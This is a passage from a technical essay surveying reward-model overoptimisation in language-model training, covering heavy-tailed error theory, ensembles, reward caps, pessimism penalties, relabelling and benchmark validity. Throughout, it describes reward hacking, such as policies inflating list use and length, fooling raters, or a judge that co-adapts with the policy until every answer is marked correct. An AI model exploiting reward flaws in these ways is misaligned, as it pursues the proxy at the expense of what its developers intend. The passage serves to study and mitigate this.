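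Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* examines scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, for a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics. In all nine additional cases that this 2026 paper reports, the top 20% of scores followed a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution was irregular. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. However, when they trained a policy under a KL penalty to search for meaningless token strings that Skywork scores highly, the scores of its outputs developed a heavier upper tail. This result does not meet the theorems' condition, which concerns the tail under the base policy, but it shows that ordinary samples can miss very high scores that a search finds.

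In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found that the tails varied widely. This suggests that pooling prompts could hide a few with unusual tails. However, the scores have a fixed maximum, and Hsu, Lei and Chen call a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to it, so their results are not evidence of heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

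All these tests have trouble detecting rare errors. Suppose only one answer in 100,000 has an error with a 1/t² tail, and the rest have none. A sample of 30,000 answers would miss such errors entirely 74% of the time. Yet the KL divergence needed to gain 20 points, at t = 1,000,000, would be only 0.00027 nats, compared with 0.00015 if every answer had such an error. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) criticises the method of Kwa and colleagues, who neither fitted the standard distribution for values above a high threshold nor checked whether the estimated shape stayed stable as the threshold moved.

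The tests also measure the tail of the proxy reward, not of its error. A light-tailed proxy usually means a light-tailed error, but the two could differ if extreme errors cancelled extreme gold rewards. There are finitely many texts of limited length, so no reward model is strictly heavy-tailed. The theorems still matter in practice if the scores follow a power law far enough out to make exploitation very easy.

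Even then, the theorems prove only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats relies on answers that the base policy gives once in a trillion draws. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what it samples, so it would have to reach those answers through less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training would more often increase reward and KL together. They worry more about training with a fixed KL limit, because once proxy reward is large, a policy under that limit can gain more by making rare hacks more extreme than by improving its other answers.

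### Falls that need no heavy tail

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, yet the reward models tested since look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors depend on gold reward, which breaks the independence assumption. They give an example in which gold reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 for answers within one point of average and zero for all others. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, and no tail is heavy. Even so, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, so stricter selection can't push average gold reward above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but the better answers within the middling group still have an advantage, and the limit is 1.)

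Real scores show a similar pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports reward scores for 10,000 answers to each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. Suppose half the answers are correct. Their scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the scores of incorrect answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. About one answer in 125 scores above 3.5, and in that range incorrect answers are more common than correct ones. The accuracy of best-of-n therefore approaches zero as n grows.

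El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how the error's tail affects the outcome when error and goal are independent. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 0.1, the average goal is 0.90 among the top 10% by proxy, and stricter selection leaves it there. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, so further selection lowers the average goal. This decline is consistent with the cut-off theorem, because the average goal can fall from a peak without falling below its starting level.

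They also show that the goal can fall without limit if the error's tail is thickest for the options that score worst on the goal. The error can still have zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the danger.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal, each extra point of proxy reward changes the average goal by Cov(goal, proxy)/Var(proxy). This ratio is the same however strict the selection is, so the average goal either always rises or always falls as selection tightens, with no peak. They also construct a power-law case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is near its minimum of zero. Because error and goal are linked in this way, the lighter of the two error tails they compare does more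 harm. Selecting options with a proxy above 100 lowers the average goal from 1 to about 1/10,000 if the error's tail is 1/t², and to about 1/1,000,000 if it is 1/t³.

Gold reward can also fall without any random error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) studies a proxy that omits some of the features people care about, when limited resources force a trade-off between features. For example, suppose an assistant divides ten units of effort between thoroughness (a) and clarity (b), with gold reward √a + √b. The proxy counts only thoroughness. Starting from a = 2 and b = 8, optimising the proxy first raises gold reward from 4.24 to 4.47, at an even split, and then lowers it to 3.16, when all the effort goes to thoroughness.

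This result assumes that more of one feature means less of the other, and that clarity matters more as it becomes scarce. If effort were unlimited, thoroughness could increase without any loss of clarity. If the gold reward were simply a + b, shifting effort from one feature to the other would not change it.

Adding the missing feature to the proxy may not be enough. A proxy of a + 0.9b includes both features, but its maximum is still at a = 10 and b = 0. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a similar case, a restaurant whose proxy increases with both meals served and customer satisfaction but reaches its highest feasible value when satisfaction is sacrificed completely. The paper derives conditions under which catastrophe is possible, but estimating its likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies people would use.

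### Catastrophe in a large space of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues, in their March 2026 paper, ask how much a proxy must convey about people's preferences for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. Their first theorem gives a minimum amount of information:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(v, u)

Here p is the greatest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number v is the lowest acceptable value, and u is roughly the value of optimising a goal unrelated to people's preferences. KL(v, u), the divergence between coin flips with those two probabilities, is 2.3 bits for v = 0.5 and u = 0.01. If p is also one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about what people want. A preference label carries at most one bit, so collecting them takes at least 2.3 million comparisons.

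The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach a particular good outcome. The proxy therefore has to rank enough outcomes correctly that a good one comes first among those the agent can reach.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Reward models would be useless if this were true, since they work by generalising. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells that share a reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If the agent could reach some cell a tenth of the time, the minimum would drop to 23 bits. How strong the argument for catastrophe is therefore depends mostly on how large the cells are and how easily an agent can reach them,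 which Marklund and colleagues discuss but do not measure.

For a chatbot scored only on its reply to a given prompt, p is 1 because a policy can produce any text. The bound then requires only 2.3 bits. The result is much stronger for agents whose outcomes depend on events in the world.

A third theorem shows that if uninformed policies differ in quality, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some positive strength of optimisation together do better than an uninformed policy. This guarantees a positive peak budget for at least one proxy, which may not be the one a developer has.

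In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) revised their scale for catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures how far a result has moved from the value of deploying no agent towards the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world. A robot that knocks over a vase moves a tiny fraction of that distance, while an agent that undoes everything people have built moves all of it. The distance is a natural unit for the loss δ in a breakdown point. If the base policy stands in for deploying no agent, the loss on this scale is close to zero for the heavy-tailed policies that gain unlimited proxy reward at vanishing KL, because they leave gold reward almost unchanged.

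## Whether ensembles, clipping and pessimism raise the tolerance

If the analogy with robust statistics is useful, reward signals built like robust estimators should withstand more optimisation than ordinary ones. Several common remedies for overoptimisation are built this way. Taking the median score from several reward models corresponds to taking the median of a sample, and clipping a reward corresponds to limiting outliers before taking a mean. Lowering the reward for unfamiliar answers resembles the way a redescending estimator gives remote observations little or no weight. A remedy may move the peak in gold reward, make the decline after it less steep, or reduce the gain from mild optimisation, and most do more than one.

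### Five reward models with a shared flaw

Suppose five reward models all score a good answer 6, and any model that isn't fooled scores a trick answer 1. If two models are fooled and score the trick answer 50, its mean score rises to 20.6, above the good answer's 6, but its median stays at 1. As with any sample, the median of k reward models stays within the range of the correct models' scores as long as fewer than half of the models are wrong about the same answer.

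How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong together. Suppose each model overrates 1% of the base policy's answers, and any answer that fools the median outscores all the others. If the five models err independently, three or more of them coincide on about one answer in 100,000. Now add a flaw that all five models share, affecting only 0.1% of answers:

| Reward signal | Answers that fool it | Draws for best-of-n to return one half the time | Least KL for any policy to do so (nats) |
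|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 69 | 1.6 |
| Median of five, separate flaws | 0.001% | 70,000 | 5.1 |
| Median of five, with the shared flaw | 0.1% | 690 | 2.8 |

When the reward models have separate flaws, taking their median score raises the tolerance of best-of-n a thousandfold. The shared flaw reduces this gain to tenfold, and adding more models with the same flaw wouldn't help.

Taking the *minimum* of the five scores looks safer still, because an optimiser can then exploit only answers that all five models overrate. But if just one model underrates a good answer, that answer gets too low a score, which reduces the gain even under mild optimisation.

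### Ensembles in practice

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same 46,000 comparisons with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model provided the labels and the gold reward, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between models.

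Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws (8.4 nats), gold reward never fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalising variance, but it did fall with the mean when labels were noisy. At 12,500 draws, the ensembles' gold reward was about 30% higher than the single models' when labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy, partly because the single models' gold reward had declined. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty. With a single model, stopping it required a KL penalty twenty times as large, which greatly reduced gold reward.

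Ensembles looked less effective in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used human preference labels. The team pretrained five language models with different seeds and made five reward models from each. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary answers, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

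Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. In summarisation, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward still fell in some runs, most often with single models and least often with the separately pretrained ensembles. Ensembles therefore raise the peak gold reward and make the later decline less steep, and averaging doesn't seem to reduce the early gain.

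Eisenstein and colleagues also found that training exploited errors shared by every reward model in the ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. The reward models had learned similar preferences and extrapolated them in the same direction, so their scores agreed even where all of them were wrong.

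Ensembles that use less compute may make this problem worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found it about as good as three separate models. But the three outputs share all their pretraining, so they probably share more flaws than separately pretrained models do.

### Why the median has no clear advantage

If the main problem were isolated, extreme errors, the median should clearly beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues tried both and found only small differences, with the mean usually performing best or close to it.

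The median's guarantee does hold against separate errors. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tested it on a robot that combines several predictions of its next action. In the 53,704 time steps where few enough predictions were corrupted for the guarantee to apply, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the mean left it in 81–93% of those steps. However, the breakdown point did not predict how much the median improved the robot's performance. The improvement differed by a factor of two between comparable settings.

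Reward models are less independent than this. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that J correlated ones are worth:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one test, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is rough because the errors were measured against another learned judge. That judge's own random errors look like a shared error of the panel, while any mistakes it has in common with the panel go unnoticed.

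Afrin and Shihab also prove that, for light-tailed errors, the amount by which an ensemble overrates the winner of best-of-n is at most proportional to

√(log n / effective number)

For a fixed limit on overrating, log n can therefore grow in proportion to the effective number of judges. If one judge stays within the limit up to n = 100, a panel equivalent to 1.5 independent judges does so up to 1,000, and four independent judges would do so up to 100 million.

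Penalising disagreement can't detect the part of the error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3, and only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. A test with five judges and up to 32 attempts at each maths problem compared the plain mean with the minimum, a penalty for disagreement and two more elaborate weightings, and none of them clearly beat the mean. The test was hard to learn from because the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

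Majority voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 language models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What a cap on the reward prevents

A cap replaces every score above a limit c with c. If five models' scores are capped at 8 before averaging, the trick answer from the first example gets a mean of 3.8 when it fools two models and 5.2 when it fools three. Both are below the good answer's mean of 6, so the capped mean withstands three bad models, one more than the median.

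A cap also helps a single reward model. Take the earlier example in which the proxy is right except about one answer in 10,000, a trick with a proxy reward of 6 and a gold reward of −5. If best-of-n picks at random among answers tied at the cap, its results for very large n are:

| Cap | Trick answers among those chosen | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 2.7 |
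| 4 | 76% | −2.8 |
| None | 100% | −5 |

A cap of 2.5 prevents the fall in gold reward and keeps it near the uncapped peak. With enough draws, capped best-of-n is a quantilizer, since it picks at random from the top slice of the base policy's answers. A lower cap loses some of the gain because good and excellent answers tie, while a higher cap lets the trick answers dominate. Choosing the cap therefore requires knowing roughly where the scores stop being reliable.

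In reinforcement learning, a bounded reward limits how far the best policy can move from the starting policy. If rewards lie between 0 and B and the KL penalty has strength β, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty makes no answer more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was at the start. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is therefore at most B/β. With B/β = 5, no answer becomes more than 148 times as likely, so if 0.01% of answers trick the reward model at the start, at most 1.5% do afterwards. This bound applies to the ideal policy, which actual training may not reach.

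### Experiments with bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to transform a reward during training. Their own method scores an answer by σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer from the starting policy. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference. It rises steeply at first and levels off near 1. After one pass through the data with a 2-billion-parameter policy, another language model judged the results:

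| Reward used in training | Wins against the starting policy, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score from a model that averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating the reference | 70.8% |

Clipping around the running mean probably failed because the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. Outliers can similarly shift a cut-off computed from the mean and standard deviation of the same data. Fixed ceilings did reduce overoptimisation in the same study.

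Fu and colleagues report that their method had little effect on the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. In their experiments, the transformed reward also levelled off while the win rate was still high, which gave a usable signal to stop.

Part of the benefit may come from stabilising the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training, rather than from protecting against errors in the reward model. Very large rewards destabilise the critic, which can ruin a policy even if the rewards are right. The method helped less with an algorithm that has no critic. It can't improve best-of-n with a single reward model, because a sigmoid doesn't change the order of the scores.

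Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a hard cap, which creates ties, in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, where a reward model steered text generation token by token. Capping lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96 with one steering method and raised it from 3.26 to 3.29 with another. Their alternative keeps the bound but places a steep sigmoid at a threshold calculated for each prompt, so that answers above the threshold get nearly the full reward. It reached 3.37 and 3.40 respectively. These averages come from the same reward model that steered the text, so they measure gain rather than resistance to its errors. In a separate check, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers at least as good as those from ordinary steering about two-thirds of the time.

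Some training methods reward every step of a solution, so a policy can collect more reward by adding steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two remedies from 2024, a cap on each step's reward and a bound on the change in reward from one step to the next. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

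### Marking down unfamiliar answers

*Pessimism* means lowering an answer's score when the reward model has little basis for it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so its error measures unfamiliarity. Best-of-n then chooses the answer with the highest value of

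proxy reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH-500 (harder maths) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). They trained the penalty only on GSM8K. Each cell gives peak accuracy, then accuracy at n = 512, in per cent:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
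|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and removed most of the drop that followed. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with n, but in their table it falls 1.5 points from its peak.

On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than also using the reward model, so these results don't show that the penalty made the model's scores trustworthy. Familiarity may partly measure whether an answer follows the required format. In the paper's example, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and lacked the required answer line.

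Larger networks reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but detected hacking less well, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers. A penalty based on random features instead was much weaker, with at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512.

A penalty on unfamiliar answers should complement an ensemble, since the errors that ensemble members share are most dangerous far from the training data. However, the penalty would probably miss the list habit, because each list looks like many answers in the training data and only the frequency of lists is unusual.

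### Limiting the whole distribution

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to the policy instead of to each answer. Its method draws many candidates and accepts or rejects them to imitate a policy with a chi-squared penalty. Under this penalty, an answer's probability rises roughly linearly with its proxy reward, instead of exponentially as with KL. Extra draws only bring the result closer to that fixed policy, so the gold reward levels off instead of falling. On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method kept its gains.

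The method makes performance fall less steeply after its peak but hardly raises the peak itself. Yu and colleagues note that in most settings it struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They attribute this to the way the method treats all departures from the base policy alike, whether or not the reward model is wrong there.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that no selection method can escape. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base policy's answers, and C the average probability ratio between a better policy and the base policy, measured on the better policy's answers. For any method there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

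¼ × √C × ε

The shortfall is 0.25 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 when C = 100 and ε = 0.1. Pessimism can prevent losses but can't supply information that the reward model lacks.

Soft best-of-n, which selects each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward), is a milder remedy. It helps most when the top scores are close. Suppose 74 candidates score 2 and a trick answer scores 6. With λ = 1, soft selection returns the trick answer 42% of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-n always does. If the trick answer scored 60, soft selection would return it almost every time. Capping scores at 3 first would reduce the chance to 3.5%.

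In the robot experiments of Khattar and colleagues, moderately soft selection helped a little, but the softness needed tuning. Very soft selection lost most of the gain from having 75 candidates, and no setting was best for every kind of error. They also changed the weights on safety and task progress. In the group of tasks where more candidates had done harm, safe completion then rose from 80% to 86% with more candidates. Across all the tasks held out for testing, it barely changed under the same kind of error and got worse under another.

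### Fresh labels and a new budget

None of the remedies so far adds information about what people want. A developer can add some by stopping before the peak, asking people to compare the new policy's answers, and training a new reward model with those comparisons before continuing. Each round then starts with a new allowance of optimisation.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Splitting d equally among k fresh reward models adds b·d·log k to the gold reward, because each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 with one reward model, at 7.4 nats. Four reward models used in succession, each optimised to its peak, would raise it to 5.4. The policy would then be 118 nats from where it began, because the formula adds the four distances before squaring.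 A fixed KL limit around the original policy would rule this out, so the reference policy has to move as well.

The formula implies that relabelling helps much more than labelling more of the base policy's answers. In Aouad and colleagues' model, four times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by at most 1.4 nats. Under the formula, four rounds of relabelling raise it sixteenfold. New comparisons help more when they cover the answers the policy has started to give, including its exploits, because raters can hardly miss a rare exploit once training has made it common.

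These figures are optimistic because they assume that every new reward model is as accurate about its policy as the first was about the base policy, and that there is always as much left to improve. The extra term also grows without limit as the stages get shorter, because the formula has an infinite slope at d = 0. With the best-of-n formula, the same calculation gives d(a − b·d/k), which never exceeds a·d however short the stages are. Both formulas still put the peak k times further away and k times as high.

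On this view a reward model only has to withstand optimisation until the next update, so a developer could compare its tolerance with the distance the policy moves in one round. The argument is persuasive for ordinary chatbot training, where the developer can discard a bad intermediate policy. It is weaker if the policy acts in the world between updates, since some harm can't be undone. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. OpenAI, for example, had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it traced the goblin habit to a faulty reward.

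Relabelling can't correct mistakes that the raters keep making, such as approving the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Letting models label their own answers is even riskier. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a policy and its judge may adapt to the same errors, which can accumulate until the judge marks every answer correct.

Nobody seems to have measured the log k term directly. The closest recent evidence comes from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns a reward from expert solutions and updates it three times for every policy update. Accuracy on GSM8K was between 52% and 58% across five clipping ranges, and 58% without clipping. Frequent updates may make clipping unnecessary, but the comparison didn't include a fixed reward model. Coste and colleagues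 left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on new human labels.

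## Accuracy and robustness in reward models

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that a model ranks correctly. Accuracy takes little compute to measure, while measuring tolerance to optimisation takes hundreds of thousands of sampled answers or a series of training runs. Developers can use a benchmark score as a proxy for tolerance if the two rise together, but picking the most accurate reward model may be a mistake if improving one reduces the other. Robustness involves a trade-off in both statistics and image classification, but for different reasons, and neither result applies directly to reward models.

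### The price of robustness in statistics

Robust estimators lose some precision on clean data. Statisticians measure this loss by *efficiency*, the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the robust one. In a large sample, an estimator's variance is the average square of its influence function divided by the number of observations. For standard normal data, the best estimator is the mean, and its squared influence averages 1. The median's influence always has size 1.253, so its square is 1.57. The median's efficiency is 1/1.57, or 64%, so the median of 1,000 observations is about as precise as the mean of 637.

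| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% cut from each end | 10% | 94% |
| Median | 50% | 64% |
| S-estimator | 50% | 29% |
| MM-estimator | 50% | 95% |

An S-estimator chooses the centre, or the regression line, that minimises a robust measure of the spread around it. The usual version reaches a breakdown point of 50% by ignoring everything more than about 1.5 standard deviations away, which discards a lot of good data. Victor Yohai's MM-estimator, from 1987, starts from the S-estimate and its measure of spread, then refines the centre with a cut-off of about 4.7 standard deviations. It keeps the S-estimator's breakdown point and recovers nearly all the efficiency, but moderate errors inside the wider cut-off can move it further than they would move the S-estimate.

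Even in statistics, a high breakdown point doesn't require low efficiency. In reward modelling, the closest equivalent to trading efficiency for robustness is a loss function that resists flipped labels but needs more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. This trade-off has little to do with how a trained reward model behaves when someone searches for its errors.

### Accuracy and small changes to an image

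In image classification, the adversary changes each image slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that classifiers trained against stronger adversaries were less accurate on unaltered images, and argues that this loss may be unavoidable.

A version of the paper's theoretical example shows why. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. Each of a hundred weak features equals 0.3 times the class plus standard normal noise. Averaging the weak features gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can shift every feature by 0.6 can make the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class, and averaging them is then right 0.1% of the time. A rule that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Any classifier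 that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time under this attack.

TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, lets developers choose a point between the two aims. It splits the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to flip them. The training loss is then

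ordinary loss + β × (largest change in the prediction that an allowed attack can cause)

and a larger β buys stability at the expense of accuracy. There was also evidence from networks that nobody had trained to be robust. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a comparison of 18 image classifiers in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable.

The reply came in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an adversary can move each image by any distance less than r. To build one for two classes, score an input by

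(distance to the nearest negative example − distance to the nearest positive example) / 2r

A positive example scores at least 1. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the score changes by less than 1 and stays positive. The two results don't conflict, because the classes overlap in the example with weak features. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees that such overlap doesn't cause the tradeoff seen in practice, but does not accept that a neural network can necessarily represent the ideal boundary.

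Reward models have weak features too, such as length, lists and a confident tone. These help to predict ordinary preferences, but a policy can shift all of them at once. A reward model that ignores length may therefore lose some accuracy while removing an exploit. I expect this to be the main source of any tradeoff, though it matters less as reward models get better at judging content. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly faces no tradeoff, because best-of-n can't exploit it. The analogy is also loose because an image adversary is limited to small changes, whereas an optimiser can choose any text.

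### Two reward models compared

Suppose the gold reward of ordinary answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one answer in 10,000 is bad, with a gold reward of −5. Model A ranks 95% of pairs correctly but gives the bad answer its top score. Model B adds symmetric noise with a standard deviation of 0.73 to every score, so it ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, but its errors don't favour the bad answer.

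For normally distributed scores, accuracy depends only on the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This gives ρ = 0.99 for A on ordinary answers and 0.81 for B. The average gold reward of best-of-n among ordinary answers is ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Using the earlier formula for the chance of drawing a 1-in-10,000 answer, the results are:

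| n | Chance that A returns the bad answer | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.40 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.76 | 3.12 |

A is the better choice up to about n = 700, and B is better after that. A's flaw would barely affect a benchmark score. Only one pair in 5,000 contains a bad answer, so the flaw lowers A's accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

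The example proves that accuracy doesn't determine tolerance, but it doesn't involve a trade-off between the two. A would beat B at every n if both models had the flaw or if neither did.

### What benchmark scores predict

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested how well different benchmark designs predict overoptimisation. They took 14 public reward models and had each pick the best of up to 1,024 solutions to 500 maths problems, where the gold reward is simply whether the answer is correct. For each reward model they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold curves and calculated

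γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve)

They then built 16 benchmarks from the same problems and compared each one's scores with γ. The table gives r², the share of variation in γ that the benchmark score explains, for answers from two different policies:

| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | One, from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
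| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for maths, predicts almost nothing. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can tell them apart by length without checking the mathematics. In the last two designs, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if every correct solution outscores every incorrect one, so one overrated wrong answer is enough to fail. This is much closer to what best-of-n requires.

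These results are good evidence that a well-designed accuracy test is informative about overoptimisation, at least in mathematics. However, γ is not a breakdown point. If gold reward rises steadily at half the rate of proxy reward, γ is 1 even though more optimisation never does harm. The experiment also capped n at 1,024, so it would probably miss a flaw like model A's.

Kim and colleagues also warn against tuning a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. The benchmark design that best predicted results after reinforcement learning had an r² above 0.83 with those results, compared with 0.74 for a design whose r² with γ was close to 0.9. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, though with 14 reward models the difference could be partly chance.

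Benchmark scores can predict training results poorly. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar scores on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily during training with both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. One pair of judges can't establish how often this happens, but it is enough to show that benchmark scores alone are unreliable.

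*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. It predicts results better than two older benchmarks of this kind, but its ranking of reward models correlates at only 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-n and 0.37 with that under reinforcement learning. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the test covered six reward models. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the improvement over the older benchmarks may not be real.

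Accuracy can mislead partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless in reinforcement learning and some even help. For instance, scoring a mediocre answer too low could keep a policy from settling on it. The paper's alternative measures weight errors by the harm they do. They usually predict the trained policy's performance better than accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak.

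### A perfectly accurate model can teach slowly

Accuracy also leaves out how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, reinforcement learning barely changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The paper proves that the training time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to

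(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises this minimum time tenfold.

To test the idea, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between gold scores while preserving their order, so that it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. After one pass through the training prompts, they compared each reward model's properties with the gain in gold reward:

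| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

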